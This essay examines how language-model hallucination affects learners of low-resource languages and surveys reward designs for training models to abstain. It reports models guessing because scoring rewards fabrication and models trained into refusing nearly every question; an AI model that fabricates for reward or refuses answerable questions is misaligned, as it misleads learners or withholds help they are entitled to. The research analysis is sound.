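Prior knowledge makes a large difference to how well people detect errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. All the students had taken, or were taking, a relevant course. They accepted wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time. Treating acceptance as high confidence and rejection as low confidence gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the laypeople who read ordinary explanations. The sample is tiny, and students asked to judge solutions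 are presumably more alert than usual. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a survey, similarly found that computer engineering students mostly caught errors in coding and technical topics, which they knew.

Two experiments are more encouraging. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. The learners received either no feedback or AI feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. Those whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who had none. They also spent longer and were more confused, so the researchers suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback.

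However, the study reports no significant improvement for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, the condition most like a vocabulary list that mixes real and invented words. A student can learn to ignore a tutor who is always wrong, but that rule doesn't work when the tutor is sometimes right.

In the other experiment, reported in *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) told all 165 physics students to treat GPT-4o as a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Students who discussed their mistakes on a first test with GPT-4o scored 73.2% on a second test, compared with 62.7% for those who discussed the history of physics with it.

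So a student can learn from an unreliable tutor, at least in physics. But the website had already used an answer key to show the students which answers were wrong. The students could also think about whether a claim about a falling ball made sense, whereas nobody can work out by thinking whether a string of sounds means "borrow". The result may carry over to grammar, where a learner can compare a rule with examples she trusts, but probably not to vocabulary.

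Learners can also keep repeating an AI's errors after the lesson ends. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified 60 images of tissue with help from an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more without help. They tended to repeat the AI's errors in the second task, although they had a simple rule for classifying the images correctly. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced this more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in a later experiment, people who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. A language learner deliberately memorises what the model tells her, so its errors are likely to last at least as long.

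### What a hedge is worth

Hedges help the learner only if the model hedges mostly wrong answers. Suppose it gives her 100 words, gets 40 right, and hedges 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It hedges 48 wrong words and 8 right ones, leaving 12 wrong and 32 right unhedged.

share of unhedged words that are right = 32 ÷ (32 + 12) = 73%

share of hedged words that are right = 8 ÷ (8 + 48) = 14%

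Hedges can be useful without being very precise. If she keeps only the unhedged words, she gets 32 of the 40 correct ones and 12 false ones. These hedges have an AUROC of 0.8, within the range Yona and colleagues give for most published results on factual questions.

If the model hedges every word, a hedged word is right 40% of the time, which is what the learner would expect with no hedges at all. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty in their follow-up study. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

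The learner also has to know that the hedges are good, and the list itself can't tell her. Here are three models that each get 40 words right and hedge 56 of the 100:

| | Hedged words | Share right | Unhedged words | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful hedges | 8 right, 48 wrong | 14% | 32 right, 12 wrong | 73% |
| Random hedges | 22 right, 34 wrong | about 40% | 18 right, 26 wrong | about 40% |
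| Backwards hedges | 32 right, 24 wrong | 57% | 8 right, 36 wrong | 18% |

She sees 56 hedged words and 44 unhedged ones in every case. To tell which model she has, she would need to know which words are right, and that is what she asked the model. Asking for another thousand words won't help, because she can't check those either.

A model's hedges may be unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Rathi and colleagues told three models to express how confident they were in their answers to exam questions. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful.

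### A product whose quality stays hidden

Economists have studied markets in which buyers face the same difficulty. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) distinguishes three kinds of quality. A buyer can judge some before paying, such as the colour of a coat, and others only after using the product, such as the taste of tinned fish. Credence qualities, the third kind, are expensive to judge even afterwards. One of the paper's examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she never finds out whether she needed the operation.

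For a learner who never meets a Cree speaker, the accuracy of the word she is taught for "borrow" is a credence quality, meaning that she cannot check it even after she has learned the word. She can feel that she is making progress whether or not the word exists.

When a learner cannot check what she is taught, her satisfaction is poor evidence of its quality. Students in the experiment by Weijers and colleagues rated 91% of their discussions of physics mistakes as helpful, although GPT-4o got about 41% of the test questions wrong when it answered them alone. The students did learn, but a developer who relies on ratings will reward whatever learners can notice, such as speed, friendliness and tidy formatting.

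The comparison with credence goods is limited because Darby and Karni wanted to explain fraud, in which the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. The surgeon can see the appendix, but a developer often doesn't know whether the model's word for "borrow" is real. Making developers more honest would not be enough, because someone would first have to find out how accurate the model is in that language.

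### Goldman's test for experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Each is weaker when the expert is an AI model, some more so than others.

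Goldman's novice has trouble judging human experts' arguments because she can't assess most of the premises. She might instead watch how well each expert answers objections, but Goldman warned that skilled debaters can seem better informed because they are polished. Models are polished on every subject. A learner who asks why a word means "windmill" will probably get a fluent etymology, but Jung and Gonen found that models fabricate especially often about where terms come from. Contradictions are more useful to her. When ChatGPT gave *nīhithaw* two unrelated meanings, a reader who knew no Cree could see that at least one was doubtful.

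A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. Two models may similarly have learned a small language from the same few web pages and picked up the same errors. Suppose the learner's model gets 40 of 100 words right, and a second model agrees on 32 of those. If it also agrees on 6 of the 60 wrong words, 84% of the words they agree on are right. If it agrees on 30 of the wrong words, only 52% are. The learner can't tell which case she is in, but disagreement is still a useful warning, since two different words for "beaver" are probably not both right.

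A novice judging an expert can look at degrees, licences and the opinions of other specialists. The nearest equivalents for models are benchmark scores and the developer's reputation, which mostly concern other subjects. A mathematics degree doesn't qualify someone to teach Cree, but it's easy to trust a model to teach it because the model writes excellent English and proves theorems. An appraisal by people who know the language would be much better evidence. A buyer can learn more about that book from Arppe's check of fifteen Plains Cree words than from any general benchmark, but few small languages have had even that much checking.

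A model has no personal stake in the word for "borrow", so a learner who asks about its interests and biases has to consider the company that trained it, which wants people to keep using its product. That is a reason for some general distrust, but it applies equally to every word on the list. Like constant hedging, it can lower her confidence in all the words without helping her decide which ones to trust.

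Goldman put most hope in track records. A novice can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but can see on the day whether it was right. A language learner can't check vocabulary by waiting in this way unless they meet a speaker. People also don't always hold the mistakes they notice against the source. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students thought less of a tutor after a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

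Judging the model's hedges by a language she can check could mislead her badly. Suppose the model gets 90% of French words right and, as in the first example, hedges on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Its unhedged French words are right 97% of the time and its hedged ones 69%. She would conclude that a hedge is a minor warning and that an unhedged word is almost certainly right. But with the same hedging rates in the small language, unhedged words are right 73% of the time and hedged ones 14%. A hedged French word is nearly as reliable as an unhedged word in the small language because the model is more accurate in French overall.

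A short track record in the language itself would solve this problem. Suppose she can ask a fluent speaker about ten hedged and ten unhedged words. With the useful hedges, about seven of the unhedged words and one or two of the hedged ones should be right. If the hedges were random, the unhedged group would have at least six more correct words than the hedged group only about once in 200 tests. She would have to repeat the test when the developer replaced the model, because a new version may hedge differently.

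## How can a model be trained to admit that it does not know?

Ordinary training discourages a model from telling the learner when it is unsure. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model has a 20% chance of getting the Cree word for "borrow" right. A guess scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Because wrong answers lose no points, guessing scores higher on average even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right.

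Most of the other scoring methods researchers have tried greatly reduce fabrication, but they usually also make the model give fewer correct answers. A badly chosen method can train a model to decline every question.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades each reply against a rubric, and admitting ignorance may still score lower than a decent reply that contains a fabrication.

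They argue that adding more tests for fabrication won't solve this, because a model that learns to abstain scores higher on those tests but lower on all the others. A single test can cure a habit such as starting every reply with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, as it often will for a small language, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

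*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correct answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 6% to zero.

### A penalty for wrong answers

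The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. The test states a confidence threshold t, and the scores are:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Answering scores higher than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, meaning that the chance of being right must exceed the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%.

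Model C from the vocabulary example got 32 of its 40 high-confidence words right, but only 8 of the other 60. Its total score depends on the penalty and on how many words it answers:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 40 | Declines all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −20 | 24 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −140 | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −500 | −40 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, Model C scores 8 points lower if it declines the doubtful words. With a penalty of 1 or 3, declining them is the best policy. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it should decline every word, because none is that likely to be right.

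The right confidence threshold depends on how much harm an error does. If learning a false word sets the learner back as much as three correct words help her, the threshold should be 75%. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers in this way.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best when the penalty is small, and a model that often abstains scores best when it is large, so no single model is best in general. If the threshold is stated, the same model can adjust when it answers. Developers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers rises with the threshold.

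Stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, though. DeepSeek-V3 made up Kalai's birthday despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. Training also has to score the model's answers by that rule.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues keep the model answering every question, but make it state its confidence and reward it for both:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

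Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

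The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. If it has two candidates for "borrow", one with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 10% chance, honest confidence gives an average reward of 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Claiming 90% confidence in the first would give an average of −0.27.

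The reward needs both parts. If it were only the squared gap, the model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 30% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Some measures of calibration would not work as the second part. With the logarithmic score, another standard choice, the honest answer would average about −0.31 even with the point for correctness, so nonsense at 0% confidence, which scores 0, would still do better.

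Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets of general knowledge, maths and science.

| | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
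|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for both | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained for correctness alone, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with the combined reward corrected much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, so a stated confidence of 80% could be far from the model's actual accuracy. But AUROC, which matters more for choosing which words to keep, barely fell.

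Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its doubts reduced its ECE on HotpotQA slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. However, it could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

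### Points for "I don't know"

Other researchers give abstention its own score. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model does best on average if it answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". If both score −1, no reply is above average, so training doesn't make "I don't know" more likely. It does if "I don't know" scores 0 and wrong answers still score −1.

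The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model could read retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, wrong answers also fell, from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers slipped from 40.1% to 38.7% and abstentions rose from 15% to 45%.

Results on MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that each combine several facts, are a better guide to subjects the model barely knows. Without documents to consult, Qwen2.5-7B got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong before training. After training, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Training therefore removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also more than half of the few correct ones. A learner who can't check the answers would probably still prefer the trained model, though it would rarely answer her questions.

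Wei and colleagues also tested ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns the correct answers to the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B stopped abstaining altogether, and its wrong answers across four benchmarks rose from 61% to 79%. They think that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer questions beyond its knowledge. A tutor trained on dictionary entries could develop the same problem, because it may learn to answer any vocabulary question, including questions about words that weren't in the dictionary.

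### How much is abstaining worth?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering pays when p − (1 − p) > r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
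|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at −0.5, where abstaining had no advantage. Each question had four options, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time, which was enough to meet the threshold. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question.

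Before training, Qwen3 got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the option to abstain. At a reward of 0.3, it therefore lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided, which is much better than the more than two it would have lost by abstaining at random. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The learner's questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice, and the method at first failed on open-ended maths problems. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so training had no such replies to reward, and afterwards it never abstained. The researchers got around this by first training it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, and right ones from 46% to 35%.

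### Rewards that depend on the question

A model should answer some questions and decline others, but a fixed reward applies the same rule to all of them. KARL adjusts the reward during training by checking whether any of the model's replies to a question is correct. If at least one is, the model could have answered, so correct answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1.

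Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions reward only correct answers, which encourages the model to find out what it can answer. The second stage uses the adjusted reward throughout. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
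| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL improved on the original model in both respects. But because of its caution, it still gave far fewer right answers than a model rewarded only for right answers.

KARL gives 7.8 more right answers per hundred questions than TruthRL's reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, KARL scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. TruthRL's reward does better at the 75% threshold, and a learner who memorises what she reads may well want a threshold that high.

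KARL's test can also count a word as known when the model usually gets it wrong. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a word right and makes eight attempts, at least one will be right about 83% of the time, so training will usually penalise the model for declining to answer.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also use the group to judge difficulty, but make the adjustment gradual. They start with TruthRL's scores and compare the replies using GRPO. Then they add 1 − 2s to the result for each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers that were right. This encourages abstention when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. They make the adjustment after the comparison because raising the reward for abstaining beforehand would also raise the group's average, and so weaken the reward for a rare correct answer.

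TIAR improved only slightly on TruthRL. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, once each, on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets and subsets. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31, close to the half expected by chance. They claim the best scores in five of six categories, but their table of results doesn't support this. Much of the benchmark consists of questions with false premises, missing details or no objective answer, whereas a learner's questions usually have an answer, which the model may never have learned.

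Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied the idea to a model that searches Wikipedia before answering. They first estimated p, the model's chance of success on each training question. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention about 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting they call the "courage" factor. The reward also fell if the model abstained more than expected across a batch of questions, and rose if it abstained less.

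With γ at 0.2, their preferred setting, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%. The model abstained on 19% of questions, up from 1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. At that setting, training favors answering whenever the model has more than about a 25% chance of being right. That threshold may suit a user who can check the sources, but it is far too low for one who can't. With γ at 1, the threshold is 50%, and the same model abstained on 38% of questions and got 74% of its answers right.

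Zhang and colleagues warn that such training could lead a model to refuse more questions on topics where its knowledge is weaker, including low-resource languages. They consider this safer than fabrication, but it would leave people who ask about those languages with less information. Learners would lose the most when the model refuses to explain words it could have explained correctly.

### How a model learns to decline everything

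Granite refused every question, and a search model trained by Zhang and colleagues came close. When they trained it without first showing it examples of good searches, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made it refuse 99.9% of questions. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so it should have attempted any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right. With no reward for abstaining, the same model learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly.

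Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions score higher. The model therefore abstains more often, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score, so the model can't learn from the differences between them.

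*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient…* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. The rest of the title refers to a second safeguard, the KL anchor, which penalizes a model for moving too far from the original model. Developers rely on it to stop training from going badly wrong.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability P, which depends on an internal score v that training can raise or lower. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and p is again the chance of being right. The push that training gives to v is:

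P(1 − P) × [p − (1 − p)λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, p − (1 − p)λ, is the average gain from answering. The last part is the anchor, which pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with strength β. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Both therefore have less effect as the model stops answering. Increasing β doesn't fix this unless β is far larger than developers normally use, because the same factor shrinks the anchor.

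This explains why a model gets stuck. It would stop answering questions it knows for a different reason, which is that questions share the same internal signals. Suppose a model knows 40 words with 90% certainty and 60 words with 10% certainty, and it gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for an error. Answering the 40 gains 32 points on average, and answering the 60 loses 48. If training could adjust each word separately, the model would keep answering the 40 and stop answering the 60. If training can only make the model more or less willing to answer in general, it improves the total by making the model less willing, and the model stops answering the 40 along with the rest. Meanwhile the average score rises from −0.16 towards zero, so a developer watching the score would see steady improvement.

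Training can collapse a model into abstaining on every question only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal, and the model can choose to abstain during training. Vocabulary in a small language would easily meet the first condition. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, a model that gets 40 of 100 words right loses 20 points overall. If each wrong answer loses 3, it loses 140.

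GRPO adds another problem because it divides each reply's score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose seven replies abstain and one is wrong. If the wrong reply loses 3 points, its adjusted score is −2.65. If it loses 9 points, its adjusted score is still −2.65, because the spread also triples. So when a model rarely answers, the size of the penalty has no effect, and training works as if the penalty were 1. A developer who chose a 75% confidence threshold to protect learners would be training towards 50%.

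Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. The model still got 94 to 97% of them right when the researchers forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but began to recover after more than 6,000 steps.

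The researchers built their question mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, and had the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They did not test refusals in free text. TruthRL shows that collapse isn't inevitable. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B initially gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, but after training it still answered about a third of the questions. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because answering didn't score worse than refusing across its training data. They also note that TruthRL's penalty was already 1, so GRPO's adjustment changed nothing.

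### Answer first, abstain later

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer bases the reward on both, much as Damani and colleagues do. When people use the model, a rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Since the model always answers in training, it always gets feedback on whether it was right.

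They make one change to the reward, which is to give correctness a weight α greater than 1. With honest confidence, the average reward is then:

(α − 1)p + p²

Damani and colleagues use a weight of 1, which leaves only p². This is nearly flat close to zero, so a model that raises its chance of getting a rare word right from 1% to 2% gains only 0.0003 in reward. With a weight of 2, it gains about 0.01, over thirty times as much. The difference matters most in subjects with little data, where many of a model's initial answers are almost never right.

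Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 on the same mixture of questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. But the confidence scores came from a probe of the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would state them accurately in a reply.

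Besides being stable, this design makes the threshold easy to adjust for a language tutor, because it is applied to a confidence score rather than built into training, where it would be hard to change afterwards. The same model could show a fluent speaker every candidate for "borrow" and show a beginner only those scored above 75%.

### Training on a listener's reaction

The model still has to express its numerical confidence in a form the learner understands. Earlier research trained models on what a listener would conclude from their wording. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had one model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, while another played a listener who accepted or rejected each reply. They told the listener to ignore its own knowledge and blanked out the answer in each reply, so that it had to judge how confident the reply sounded.

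They then paired replies and trained the first model to prefer the better one in each pair. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best. A right answer that it rejected ranked lower, and a wrong answer that it accepted ranked lowest. This ranking suits a learner who would rather miss a word than memorise a wrong one.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the trained model in a small test with five annotators. On questions whose answers they did not know, the annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral-7B and 17 from the trained version. They accepted nearly as many right answers from the trained version (30) as from the original (31). The trained model also abstained on about 25% of questions, compared with under 1% before training, although none of its training examples contained an abstention.

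The model learned to hedge more when it was wrong, and to add more detail or take an authoritative tone when it was right. For example, it explained one correct answer with "Duh". This could mislead a learner in a subject where the model is often wrong without any internal sign of it, because people already trust longer explanations too much.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends calibration from single answers to longer texts. It calls a model calibrated if someone who reads its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a page of notes on Cree verbs would be well calibrated if a student who read it and felt 70% sure of various verb forms was right about 70% of them. The definition covers everything on the page that affects her confidence, including examples and tone.

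Damani and colleagues discuss LACIE as an earlier way of training models to express confidence, and their own reward replaces LACIE's listener with a formula. The formula takes less computation and is backed by a proof, but it doesn't measure how people read the result. A developer could combine the two methods by training the model's numerical confidence first and then its wording, with listeners who speak the learner's language. Both methods require someone to know which answers are right, even if a model acts as the listener.

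## Does trained caution carry over to subjects without an answer key?

To reward a model for admitting ignorance, a developer needs an answer key, meaning a trusted set of correct answers. Damani, Wei and their colleagues had answer keys because they trained on general-knowledge questions. A language with a few dozen speakers may have no key beyond a short word list. Developers can therefore train caution most easily on subjects where the user could have looked up the answer, and someone learning Cree has to hope that the caution carries over.

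Whether trained caution carries over depends on what the model learned. If it learned to act on an internal sign of ignorance, it should decline to guess the Cree word for "borrow" as readily as it declines to guess an obscure birthday, provided that the sign also appears for Cree. But it may have learned only which kinds of question went badly in training, such as questions about minor sporting results. It would then go on guessing at vocabulary questions, which look nothing like those. Either model could do well on questions like the ones it trained on, so a developer has to test it on other kinds of question to find out what it learned.

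### Leading models where a key exists

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that measures both knowledge and caution. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company has since dropped questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

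In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. The rest follows by arithmetic:

- wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12
- declined or partial answers: 100 − 79 − 12 = 9
- "hallucination rate": 12 ÷ (12 + 9) = 57%
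- share of its full answers that are wrong: 12 ÷ (79 + 12) = 13%

The published scores are rounded, so the 57% could be anything from 51% to 63%. The 13% is accurate to about a point.

Fable's 57% hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often Fable gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Of all the answers a user sees, about 13% are wrong.

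Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, a Gemini 4 model would answer about 67 questions in 100 and get one or two wrong, or 2% of its answers. If it got only 30 in 100 right, about 9% of its answers would be wrong. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 21% before its answers were as unreliable as Fable's. Someone who can't check the answers is therefore probably safer with Gemini, although Fable would give them at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions.

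The net score doesn't show this because it subtracts only one point for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score 43, and a Gemini 4 model would score higher with about half the questions right.

However, a low hallucination rate isn't enough. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. If it got 5 questions in 100 right, it would get 7 or 8 wrong and decline the other 87 or so, which means about 60% of the answers it gave would be false.

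So the user should care most about the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and then about how many right answers it gives. Unfortunately, the first figure depends heavily on how much the model knows, so she can't take Fable's 13% from law and medicine and apply it to Cree. The hallucination rate is a better candidate for carrying over, because it describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. Here is what would happen to a list of 100 words if it did carry over:

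| Words the model gets right | Wrong words at a 57% rate | Share of its answers that are wrong | Wrong words at a 4% rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 13% | 1 | 1% |
| 40 | 34 | 46% | 2 | 6% |
| 10 | 51 | 84% | 4 | 26% |

With 40 words right, the learner would get a list that is nearly half wrong from one model and a short but mostly correct list from the other. This assumes that each model is as cautious about vocabulary as it is about law, and the benchmark offers little evidence on that. Artificial Analysis breaks the scores down by field, but it scales them to compare models within each field, so they don't show whether a model is equally cautious across fields.

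There is some evidence of modest carry-over. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so the models evidently haven't just memorised the public questions. But the private questions cover the same topics, so this result doesn't show that caution carries over to a subject as different as Cree.

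The benchmark may also change what developers train for. Kalai and colleagues complained that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A developer can therefore move a model up the ranking by making it decline more often, at least on the topics in the test.

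### What developers report

Developers publish some results in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives models' net scores on three sets of difficult factual questions, answered without web search. Mythos Preview scored highest, which Anthropic takes as a sign of better calibration, but a higher net score doesn't show this because it can also come from knowing more. If two models each answer all of 100 questions, one that gets 80 right has a net score of 60 and one that gets 50 right scores 0, though neither has shown any caution.

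The same card has a multilingual test that comes closer to the learner's situation, using ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of the 12 when Google built the dataset, so the fact probably appeared in very few places in the model's training data. Google then translated every question into the other 11 languages, so a model may have to recall in Hindi a fact it learned in Hebrew.

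All 12 languages have plenty of text, though, so only the facts are rare. Anthropic also reports the outcome as a net score, which again mixes knowledge with caution. Counts of right, wrong and declined answers for each language would be much more useful, because they would show whether Claude declines more often in the languages where it knows less.

Caution doesn't even carry over reliably from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The two versions have about the same net score, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the change. The earlier Fable 5 had a similar profile. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience in June 2026 but fifteenth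 for avoiding hallucination.

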